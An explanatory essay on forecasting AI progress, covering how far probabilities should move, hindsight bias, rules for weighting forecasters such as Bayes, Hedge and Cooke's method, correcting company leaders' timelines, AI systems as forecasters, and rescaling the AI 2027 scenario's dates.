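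This correction matters most when scores are low. On FrontierMath, the top score rose from 24% around the start of 2025 to about 41% at the end. Adding the same number of points again gives 57% for the end of 2026, and multiplying the odds by the same factor gives 60%. The top score had reached 94% by September, so both forecasts would have been far too low.

Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. That may be true, but few of his later forecasts can be checked yet.

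### How far a probability should move

Forecasters can look for slow learning before anyone knows the outcome. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, each weighted by how likely they are to hold it. If that average is higher than today's probability, they should raise their forecast now.

In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this reasoning to fears about AI. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a future model will be alarmingly capable. If it is, they will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Today they should put that chance at 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If they say 10% because the model doesn't exist yet, they are ignoring something they already expect to learn.

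Carlsmith points out that the rule allows people to predict the direction of their next revision, though it is commonly misread as ruling this out. The 42% estimate has an 80% chance of rising eight points and a 20% chance of falling 32, so it will probably rise even though the expected change is zero.

Under the rule, a probability should also have at most a 50% chance of ever doubling and at most a 10% chance of rising tenfold. Carlsmith applied this to his own forecast. In a 2021 report he had put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and he more than doubled the figure soon afterwards. He had also given a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then, so the 5% implied a risk of about 8% if it did. When he pictured facing such systems, he expected to be far more worried than that. He could have noticed the mismatch in 2021 by dividing 5% by 65%.

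Cotra could have used the same method in January 2026. She gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. Other forecasters told her this seemed high. After the February result she wrote that 10% felt about right again, though her time horizon forecast had more than quadrupled. The two forecasts can be consistent, because she thinks research also needs judgement and creativity. But if she had written down in January what she would say after a 12-hour result, she could have checked whether they were. By November she was saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

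The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned the rule into a test. They square each change in a forecaster's probability and add up the squares. For someone who starts at *p* and ends up certain, the expected total is *p*(1 − *p*). Starting from 20%, that is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16.

A single jump from 20% to 100% is a squared change of 0.8², or 0.64, and a single drop from 20% to zero is a squared change of 0.04. If the 20% was right, the jump happens one time in five and the drop four times in five, so the average is 0.16, as required. A large jump is therefore not in itself a sign of error.

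Four equal steps from 20% to 100% also give 0.16, because each step contributes 0.04. That matches the expected movement, but the same pattern would be suspicious as a habit. A forecaster who always moved to the right answer in four equal steps would total 0.16 when the event happened and only 0.01 when it didn't, for an average of 0.04, a quarter of the expected movement. Such a forecaster would be underreacting, using only part of the early evidence for the right answer. An average well above 0.16 would suggest overreacting to news that later turns out not to matter.

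One run of revisions in the same direction is weak evidence that a forecaster updated too slowly. Suppose an ideal forecaster's probability moves up or down by 20 points with equal chance until it reaches zero or 100%. Starting from 20%, it will rise four times in a row one time in 16. Of the forecasts that end at 100%, five in 16 get there without ever falling. Testing for slow updating therefore requires many questions, and a set of AI benchmarks that all rise together counts as only a few.

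### Why dates can drift later

Median dates follow different rules from probabilities, and people sometimes accuse forecasters of bad faith for correctly changing them. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in each of the 20 years from 2027 to 2046. The median is the end of 2036. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, 15 equally likely years remain and the median moves to the middle of 2039. The date has moved by two and a half years, though the forecaster has learned only that AGI didn't arrive in those five years.

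The mean of the original forecast is 2036.5. There is a 95% chance that 2027 passes without AGI, which moves the mean half a year later, and a 5% chance that AGI arrives that year, which moves it nine and a half years earlier, so the expected change is still zero. Until AGI arrives, we see only the small delays. A forecaster whose timeline slips a few months in an uneventful year may therefore be updating well, and a timeline that never slips may need an explanation.

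By the same reasoning, dates that keep moving earlier are more informative. AI researchers' median date for machines that do every task better than people moved earlier in all three surveys after the 2016 one, even though time without news pushes a date later. Different people answered each time, and three changes in one direction could be luck. But most of the movement came in the first survey after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that many researchers didn't take the underlying research into account until they saw a product.

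### Remembering what one knew

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average, while those he had told that the British won put it at about 57%.

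Fischhoff told another group that the Gurkhas had won. They put the probability of a Gurkha victory at about 38%, compared with 21% among people who had heard no result. So being told an outcome makes it seem more likely, even when the outcome is false. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, they still gave it too high a probability.

A bias of this size would ruin a self-assessment. Someone who gave an event a 34% chance gets a Brier score of 0.44 if it happens. If they remember giving it 57%, they will calculate a score of 0.18 and see little to learn from. Hindsight can also make people too harsh on themselves, because the clue that mattered is now easy to tell from the many that didn't. The only good protection is a written forecast with its reasons, such as Cotra's January post, which recorded the 24-hour figure and where it came from.

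If enough people forecast a number, somebody will be close by luck. The reasons forecasters published beforehand are therefore more useful than their numbers for finding someone who read the evidence correctly.

A single miss is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that his 80% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time and that they contain it only 50% of the time. One miss raises the probability that they are too narrow from 50% to 71%, and a second independent miss raises it to 86%. After one miss he should widen his ranges somewhat, but he doesn't yet have good reason to replace his method.

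### Noise or a new trend

Cotra revised her forecast after one measurement, which was weak evidence about the trend. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from five hours in late November, the old trend predicted about 6.4 hours by early February and the faster 2025 trend predicted about 8.2, both inside the interval. If we use the interval's width as a rough guide to the error, the result favours the faster trend by 2 to 1 at most. The starting point was also uncertain, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, though the two models were tested on many of the same tasks, so their estimates probably share some of the error.

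In April, Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact. He quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

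Cotra knew about the noise and had other reasons to revise. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, and AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Her best reason was the trend she had neglected in January, which would have justified a higher forecast even if METR had never tested Opus 4.6.

The scale used to measure AI progress can make its pace appear to change. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, while above that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

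By Lee's figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024, so models crossed most of the easy stretch between those dates. That may explain part of the speed-up that METR says began in 2024. It can't explain the growth in 2025, when the record rose from about 40 minutes to about five hours.

In November 2026 METR reported a further change of pace. Scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

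Those scores can also be fitted with a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user replotted them as one large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, so this version still includes some acceleration. The distinction matters for forecasts because a jump happens once, while a steeper slope adds more every year. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a jump with no change of slope could fit the public models alone, but not the unreleased ones. Outsiders can't take the argument much further because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report.

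Mowshowitz also says that anyone who changed their mind a lot because of the report must have made a mistake earlier. That doesn't follow from the expected-update rule, which allows large jumps when something unlikely happens. But he points out that six weeks before the report, the document accompanying Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the acceleration "very unexpected" and moved their dates earlier. These forecasters can now check whether they read the earlier estimate and, if so, why they gave it little weight.

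A trend can also hold on benchmarks but be weaker on real work. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work than the well-known charts imply. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon on such work grew far more slowly between June and October than those charts would predict. If he is right, someone who has learned to expect faster progress on benchmarks shouldn't automatically expect it on real research work.

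### Trying the new rule on old forecasts

Yudkowsky's condition is that a forecaster should test any new rule on questions other than the one that prompted it. Cotra's rule of using the previous year's trend works well for the time horizon in 2025. The trend since 2024 had a doubling time of 118 days, and horizons then doubled about every 107 days. But this test uses the same measure that prompted the rule, only a year earlier, so it is hardly independent.

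The rule fails on the MATH benchmark. The record rose from about 7% to 50% in the year to June 2022. An equal gain over the next year, whether measured in percentage points or as a multiple of the odds, would have brought it to about 93% by June 2023. The actual result was 69.6%, much closer to Jacob Steinhardt's forecast, which didn't assume a repeat.

The rule would have slightly improved Cotra's forecast of AI revenue in 2025. She had heard that revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year. Applying that growth rate to the correct starting figure gives $19 billion to $26 billion, which is closer than her forecast but still below the actual total of just over $30 billion. Much of the improvement comes from correcting the starting figure.

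Steep trends have also broken before. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months. Later estimates put the doubling time at six to ten months. Over five years, computing would grow by a factor of about 200,000 if it doubled every 3.4 months, but only about 180 if it doubled every eight months.

An even simpler lesson, "expect faster progress", does worse. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark, and many other people who forecast SWE-bench Verified also overestimated it. If she had applied that lesson a year earlier, most of her benchmark forecasts would have been less accurate. Lowering all her forecasts in response to the 2025 results would have put her time-horizon forecast for 2026 even further off.

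A more modest rule that does better on these cases is to calculate where each plausible trend leads before choosing a number, and to give a range that includes all of the results. In January this would have raised Cotra's 80th percentile above 54 hours, and on MATH it would have produced a wide range that included 69.6%. The drawback is a less precise forecast when the old trend continues. The rule wouldn't have corrected the forecasts for FrontierMath in 2026, since neither way of extending the previous year's gain came close to 94%.

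Arnold advises people to err on the side of generalising too much and to cut back when it starts causing problems. That suits puzzles, where the next test comes within minutes, but a forecaster may wait a year to find out that a rule is bad. Also, anyone who tries enough rules on a few failed forecasts will find one that fits them all by chance. It is safer to set aside some old forecasts, both successes and failures, and use them only to test the rule once it is written down.

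## How much weight to give each forecaster

Forecasts of when AI will do most human work differ by decades, and one way to choose between them is to weight each forecaster by how well their earlier forecasts did. Bayes' rule gives the basic method. Give each view a starting weight, multiply it by *p*, the probability that the view gave to what actually happened, and rescale so that the weights add up to one:

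new weight = (old weight × *p*) / (sum of old weight × *p* over all views).

When an event happens, the change in two forecasters' relative weight depends only on the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. A forecaster who said 80% gains as much weight relative to one who said 40% as a forecaster who said 8% gains relative to one who said 4%.

### A bet on the mathematics Olympiad

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued at length about how abruptly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected weaker AI systems to have large effects on the economy before very powerful ones arrived, and Yudkowsky thought the weaker systems might matter very little. They struggled to find a question they disagreed on that would resolve soon, and settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

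Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave about an 8% chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold under exam conditions between 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky had given "at least 16%" that the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano gave him a few weeks to raise the number and then treated it as exactly 16%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that the question had resolved yes.

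Suppose both men start with a weight of one half, and each weight is multiplied by the probability that man gave to an AI winning gold. Christiano's becomes 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 and Yudkowsky's becomes 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08, which rescale to one third and two thirds. If no AI had won gold, the weights would have been 52% for Christiano and 48% for Yudkowsky. Christiano said that Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit if an AI won gold, and that he himself would gain an eighth of a bit if none did. One bit doubles a forecaster's weight relative to the other's.

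This is a modest shift for an event that both men thought unlikely. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more credit than that, and said that in that case Yudkowsky should state a higher probability in advance. A forecast of 40% would have gained Yudkowsky five to one on Christiano, but it would also have lost him more if AI had failed, so his "at least 16%" can't be scored as 40% afterwards.

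Even a two-to-one weighting may be too much. Christiano first wrote that if Yudkowsky won, Yudkowsky should get twice Christiano's weight. One commenter thought 1.05 times was about right, and Christiano moved the sentence to a footnote, agreeing that it was unreasonable as advice. Each man had thought about the question for only a few hours, and Christiano had never worked on automated theorem proving. One guess about a contest is weak evidence of whose picture of AI is better, which is what people want to know.

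How much weight Yudkowsky should get also depends on who he is compared with. Another commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. If so, Yudkowsky should gain weight relative to Christiano but lose weight relative to most people in the field.

### Four surprises or one

Multiplying probability ratios is risky when several results have the same cause. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the experts gave the actual outcome more probability than the superforecasters did on four AI questions. They gave it 2.3 times as much for the MATH benchmark, 3.5 times for MMLU, 2.2 times for QuALITY and 3.7 times for Olympiad gold. Multiplied, these ratios favour the experts by about 65 to 1, so if the two groups started with equal weights, the experts would end up with 98.5% of the total.

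That calculation treats the four results as independent, but all of them depended on language models improving faster than expected. If they were one surprise, the ratio should be between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

Multiplying forecasters' probabilities on related questions can overstate the evidence for one of them. In an extreme case, one forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress, in which case AI will pass four tests, and otherwise it will pass none. A rival agrees except that she puts the chance at 25%. If AI passes all four, multiplying the ratios of their answers gives (25/10)⁴, or about 39 to 1 in her favour. The correct ratio is 2.5 to 1, because they disagreed only about the chance of rapid progress. Bayes' rule requires the probability each person gave to all four results happening together, which surveys hardly ever ask for.

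The usual fix is to raise the ratio to a power between zero and one. If four results have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, they carry as much information as 1.6 independent ones, so the power is 1.6/4, or 0.4. Raising 65 to the power 0.4 gives 5.3, and the experts' weight becomes 84%. A power can also account for doubt about how relevant a question is to what we care about. The commenter who wanted to give Yudkowsky 1.05 times Christiano's weight instead of twice was in effect using a power of 0.07.

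A handful of questions is too few to measure the right power, so choosing it is mostly a matter of judgement. It is best to choose it before looking at which forecasters benefit, and to check whether the answer changes much under two or three different powers.

### The Hedge rule

Computer scientists approach weighting differently. Instead of asking which forecaster is probably right, they look for a rule that does nearly as well as the best forecaster in the group, whatever happens. The best known is Hedge, from Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. Each forecaster's weight is

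starting weight × exp(−*rate* × total loss),

again rescaled to add up to one. The loss can be any score between 0 and 1 where lower is better, such as the Brier score. The rate sets how quickly weight moves away from people who do badly.

Hedge gives the same weights as Bayes' rule if the loss is the log score with its sign reversed and the rate is 1. A rate below 1 is the same as raising the forecasters' probabilities to that power before applying Bayes' rule. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) describes the weights as a posterior, the Bayesian term for a belief after seeing the evidence.

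Under the best fixed rate, the combined forecast's total loss exceeds that of the best forecaster by at most

√((*T*/2) ln *K*)

for *K* forecasters and *T* questions, according to *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022). This holds even if the questions are correlated or some of the forecasters are trying to mislead.

For 10 forecasters and 20 questions, the limit is 4.8, or 0.24 a question. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the guarantee is almost useless unless the best forecaster is nearly perfect. With 2,000 questions, the limit falls to 0.024 a question, which is useful, but no human has answered 2,000 questions about AI.

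Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, showed that a more sophisticated way of combining the forecasts gives a better guarantee for the Brier score. It keeps the total excess over the best forecaster's score below a fixed limit, however many questions there are. They tried it on football and tennis matches. Their version of the score counts the squared error for both outcomes, which doubles it. On the scale used here, the limit for ten forecasters is half of ln 10, or 1.15 in total, which is 0.06 a question over 20 questions.

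A simpler rule gives all the weight to whoever has the best record so far. It does well when one forecaster is consistently best, but *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) notes that it is less robust than Hedge. If an optimist and a pessimist take turns being right, someone who always follows last year's winner is wrong every year. AI forecasting has seen a little of this alternation. Ajeya Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were too high, and her time-horizon forecast for 2026 was too low.

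None of these guarantees helps if everyone in the group is wrong. Nearly all the forecasters with recorded probabilities thought an AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem was unlikely, and a rule that does almost as well as the best of them still does badly.

### Cooke's performance weights

Engineers and risk analysts often use a method that Roger Cooke developed around 1990. Experts first answer test questions to which the analyst knows the answers, giving ranges instead of single numbers. Each expert's weight is then

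calibration × informativeness,

or zero if calibration is below a cutoff. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges. Calibration is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a record at least as bad by chance.

Small differences between forecasters' records can produce very uneven weights. Imagine that Frank and Gina each give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the same ten quantities. One true value lands above Frank's 95th percentile, five land between his median and his 95th, and four between his 5th and his median. For Gina, the counts are three, five and two. Frank's calibration score is 0.68 and Gina's is 0.036. If their ranges are equally narrow, he gets 19 times her weight because of two questions, and a calibration cutoff of 0.05 would exclude her.

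If the quantities were AI benchmarks, one unexpectedly good model could have caused all three of Gina's misses. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) offers a correction for test questions that depend on each other. Ten questions may be too few even if they are independent. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

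Cooke and Goossens compared Cooke's weights with equal weights and with relying on the single best expert across 45 studies. Cooke's weights came first in 27 studies and beat equal weights in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke and Goossens measured success with the same formula and test questions used to set the weights. The 44 wins are therefore weak evidence of how the weights would do on new questions.

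### Why plain averages are hard to beat

The average of several forecasts can't have a worse Brier score than the average of the forecasters' scores. If two people say 90% and 50% and the event happens, their scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The gain of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts, so averaging helps more the more people disagree.

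Unequal weights improve accuracy less than one might expect. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors, and one's squared error averages 1 while the other's averages 2. Weighting them equally gives a combined forecast with an average squared error of 0.75. The ideal weights, two thirds on the better forecaster and one third on the worse, reduce that to 0.67, but giving the worse forecaster two thirds by mistake raises it to 1.0. These weights therefore beat equal weights on average only if the person setting them identifies the better forecaster more than three quarters of the time, and a short track record often doesn't justify that much confidence.

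In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe building an AI forecasting system at the hedge fund Bridgewater. They ran several AI agents on each question and asked another AI to weigh the answers and give a final probability. It did substantially worse than a plain average of the agents' answers because it gave too much weight to outlying opinions. Results improved when they told it to search for facts that would settle the disagreements instead.

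The median forecast is often a little more accurate than the mean because a few extreme forecasts hardly affect it. Alur and colleagues report that on one set of questions, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.111 using the median and 0.112 using the mean. For members of the public, whose forecasts probably include more extreme ones, the score was 0.145 using the median and 0.159 using the mean.

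A forecaster can also deserve some weight even if another source has a better record. On 1,610 questions from a betting market, the Bridgewater system scored 0.126 and the market's prices scored 0.111 (lower is better). A combination of the two still beat the market alone, because the system had found some information that wasn't in the prices.

### Making an average more extreme

Average forecasts tend to be too cautious when the forecasters know different things. If two people start from 50% and each finds separate evidence that favours an event by 4 to 1, both will say 80%, and so will their average. But their combined evidence favours the event by 16 to 1, which implies 94%. If both had got their evidence from the same article, 80% would be right.

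Extremizing means moving an average further towards 0% or 100% to make up for this. One way is to convert the average to odds, raise the odds to a power above one, and convert back. With a power of 2, 70% becomes 84%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) says researchers have widely used the technique to improve simple averages. The right amount depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), an average of close colleagues' forecasts needs little extremizing, while an average of forecasts from widely different sources needs a lot.

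People who forecast AI mostly read the same papers and follow the same benchmarks, so their averages probably need little extremizing (pushing toward 0% or 100%). Extremizing would also have made the worst misses worse. The median LEAP expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. Squaring the odds lowers that to 1.2% and worsens the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98.

### How much the choice of rule matters

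We can compare these rules using the four AI results from the 2022 tournament. The last column applies each rule's weights to the tournament's unresolved question about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists (experts gave this a 9% chance, superforecasters 1%).

| Rule | Experts' weight | Superforecasters' weight | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50% | 50% | 5.0% |
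| Bayes, one shared surprise | 74% | 26% | 6.9% |
| Hedge with Brier scores | 75% | 25% | 7.0% |
| Bayes, power of 0.4 | 84% | 16% | 7.7% |
| Bayes, four independent results | 98.5% | 1.5% | 8.9% |

(The second row uses the average ratio of 2.8, and the Hedge row uses the best fixed rate for two forecasters and four questions, which is 1.18.)

The rules produce very different weights, but the forecast varies only modestly, between 5% and 9%. Adding a third forecaster could change it as much as switching rules. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was December 2030, which suggests a forecast near 50% on a question like this. Giving him a tenth of the weight and splitting the rest equally between the other two raises the forecast from 5% to 9.5%. Choosing whom to include therefore deserves at least as much care as choosing the formula.

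### Correcting a forecaster instead of ignoring them

When a forecaster is wrong in a consistent way, correcting her forecasts is better than giving them a low weight. Carla, the overconfident forecaster in the first section, said 95% about events that happened 80% of the time. A reader who treats her 95% as 80% and her 5% as 20% gets a Brier score of 0.16, better than her own 0.18. Ignoring her and saying 50% every time would give a score of 0.25.

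Company leaders' forecasts are the obvious ones to correct. Todd's rule is that what they expect in six months takes six to 18, which means multiplying their waiting times by one to three. Under this rule, Dario Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months becomes June 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic's forecast that month of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 becomes late 2026 to about September 2030.

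The second correction is much less reliable than the first. Todd's rule summarises 18 months in which AI advanced unusually fast, and it covers predictions about the next few months, when a company's head may already have seen the next model. We have no good reason to think that errors grow in proportion for forecasts two years ahead. Using one rule for all leaders is also crude, since Elon Musk's timelines and Amodei's may need different corrections.

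Company leaders have a real motive to state short timelines, because they need investors, and the weight their forecasts deserve depends on how much that motive changes what they say. Some people would rather ignore them altogether. A reader of Todd's essay *The case for AGI by 2030* called them "outrageously motivated" and asked why anyone listens to them when nobody trusts tobacco executives on the safety of tobacco. Suppose a leader would announce "AGI within two years" 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it weren't. The announcement is then 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, so someone who thought it 20% likely should move only to 27%. If the leader would say it regardless, the announcement is no evidence either way, and correcting for bias can't make it informative.

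Agreement among several leaders is weaker evidence than it seems. Sarma and colleagues note that AI companies and forecasting communities share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. They add that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development. A leader's forecast is therefore partly a plan, which a leader with billions to spend has some power to carry out.

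Sceptics have incentives too, since a writer known for doubting AI would lose some standing by saying that it works. A sceptic's admission that a system is better than they expected is therefore stronger evidence than a claim, repeated every year, that progress has stalled.

Any correction also depends on which statements people remember. It will be too large if journalists quote only a leader's worst misses, and too small if admirers quote only the successes.

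Corrections should also be specific to the subject. In the Metaculus tournament that Prieto analysed, forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power, so raising them all would have improved the benchmark forecasts but made the computing power forecasts worse.

### Trusting people or their reasons

A forecaster's weight is a measure of how far to trust that person. Some people think readers should judge the arguments instead, and the Olympiad bet shows why the choice isn't simple. One commenter on Christiano's post gave AI a 30% chance of winning gold. When asked why, he said he just had an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. By Bayes' rule he gained nearly twice as much credit as Yudkowsky, but he gave no reasoning that readers could apply to another question.

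The case for trusting people is that most readers can't tell a good technical argument from a bad one. There are intelligent arguments for AGI in 2028 and for AGI in 2060, and a reader who goes by arguments alone may believe whichever one they read last. A track record at least shows whether a person's way of thinking has worked.

Even forecasters with good records have not been tested on the most important questions, and it is hard to tell when other people have adopted their views. If ten people adopt Kokotajlo's timeline because his 2021 forecast did well, a survey of all eleven will count one forecast eleven times. People who defer should say so, or give the estimate they held before deferring.

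Readers can also count the same evidence twice. Christiano wrote beforehand that an AI gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, which doubles the odds. He would have made that update whoever had predicted the gold. A reader who makes the same update and then moves further towards short timelines because Yudkowsky won the bet is counting much of the evidence twice.

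Reasons are most useful when a forecaster writes them down in a form others can check later. After the bet resolved, one reader said he had lost track of what caused the disagreement. Christiano had warned that the bet wouldn't settle much, because AI theorem proving had hardly any trend to extend, so the result couldn't test his belief in extending trends.

Scott Alexander openly declined to defer to two AI forecasting systems. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, he describes asking them about the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. His own movement was putting its money and energy into such a treaty. He decided the question was outside what these systems are good at, and noted that AI experts had beaten superforecasters on AI before. He also admitted that it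 was "a bad look" to reject the systems' forecasts the first time they conflicted with his worldview.

His argument is weaker than he suggests. The experts did better on questions about how good AI would become, but a treaty between two governments is much closer to the geopolitical questions on which superforecasters earned their reputation. His claim that the treaty would be a strange event with few precedents is stronger. A low probability also doesn't show that working for the treaty is a mistake. To show that, he would need a separate forecast of how much the work raises the probability.

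A reasonable compromise is to defer more to a forecaster on questions like those in their track record, and to rely more on reasons as the questions become less similar. It helps to write down one's own forecast before seeing the forecaster's, because otherwise it's hard to tell later whether one deferred or already agreed.

### AI systems as forecasters

Readers might now trust AI systems as well as human forecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten, by November 2026 AI systems matched or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. The leading systems are mostly general models that start-ups have equipped with research and forecasting tools. General models without these tools were about six months behind.

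They are also fast and cheap. Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The two systems' agreement is weaker evidence if they run on similar models and use the same websites.

The speed of AI systems could solve the problem of short records. It can take about 140 questions to tell two similar forecasters apart. A person might take years to answer that many, but an AI system can do it in an afternoon and then wait for the results. Short-range questions on politics and markets resolve every week, so a system can build a meaningful record within months. The record loses some of its value when the system's developer replaces the underlying model, because the new version is in some ways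 a different forecaster.

Researchers can also test a system on past events, but they must keep it from learning the outcomes. Alur and colleagues told their system to ignore anything published after a question's date, yet estimated that about 1.65% of search results still revealed later information. Their system scored 0.108 on 498 past questions and superforecasters scored 0.111, a difference too small to show that either forecasts better.

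Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has raised several objections to ForecastBench, the benchmark most often used for these comparisons. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the human scores date from a single round in 2024 and that the AI systems now answer different questions, many about weather, sports and financial data. Developers also enter so many systems that one may beat the human score by luck. The company has an obvious stake, but its objections are fair. They apply less to the Metaculus Cup, where people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. An AI system came third in the spring 2026 Cup, but each season has only about 50 questions, so its exact place doesn't mean much.

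Copying is a more serious problem for anyone setting weights. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment suspects that some entrants submit current market prices. Such a system would have an excellent record but add nothing to a forecast that already includes the market. Alur and colleagues found that an AI model given the market price but no news search scored 0.103, worse than the 0.096 it would have got by repeating the price. With a good search tool and no price, it scored 0.085. The fair test of an AI forecaster is therefore how much adding it improves a forecast that combines the other sources.

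Several AI forecasting abilities remain unproven. About a year before the November article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Forecasts of what a policy would cause are harder still, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The institute is testing these forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay with one decision changed. Long-range forecasts have almost no track record.

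These forecasters have predicted AI progress itself poorly. In summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI did solve one, so their Brier score was 0.90. Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that the misses since 2022 may be one large failure, because all AI abilities advance together, and that forecasts may do better in future. On that view, the misses should reduce these forecasters' weight by a small factor, as with the four tournament results. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from past frequencies works badly for AI. The two explanations lead to different weights. More benchmarks from the same fast year won't show which is right, but results from a year when progress slowed would help.

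This is not easy to correct either. Researchers at the institute said that when an AI forecaster is asked to adopt the views of people with short timelines, it raises its answers to every AI question without working out what those views imply.

Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, have called for a method of turning forecasters' records into "credibility weights" for longer-term predictions. They cite evidence from the geopolitical tournaments that weighting by track record can substantially improve accuracy, but say that extending this to distant questions is an open problem. They also see no empirical basis for deciding how much to trust AI researchers relative to superforecasters. The results since 2022 provide a little evidence for questions about benchmarks, where the experts deserve perhaps two to five times the weight of superforecasters, and almost none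 for questions about the economy or catastrophe.

One proposal is to hold frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, and AI systems could answer every question at little cost. But the organisers would still have to wait up to two years for the outcomes, and the release of a single strong model could settle many of the questions at once.

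## Using a model that has fitted so far to forecast the next stage

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, describes AI progress period by period from 2025 onwards. The most important events in the scenario come in 2027, when AI automates all coding around the start of the year and reaches superintelligence by the end. Readers can already check the early chapters, which have held up fairly well, and the authors use that fit to put new dates on the later chapters.

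### Stretching a scenario

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) sets out the method:

1. Write a detailed scenario with dates.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly on track or veering off. If they are on track, measure how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario.
4. Speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast by the same amount.

The number from step 3 is the pace multiplier. If the scenario puts a milestone 21 months after publication and reality moves at 0.75 of the scenario's pace, the milestone arrives after 21/0.75, or 28 months. Full coding automation then moves from January to August 2027. A pace of 0.75 is easy to confuse with a 25% delay, but it makes everything take a third longer. A 25% delay, such as five months instead of four, is a pace of 0.8, which turns 21 months into about 26.

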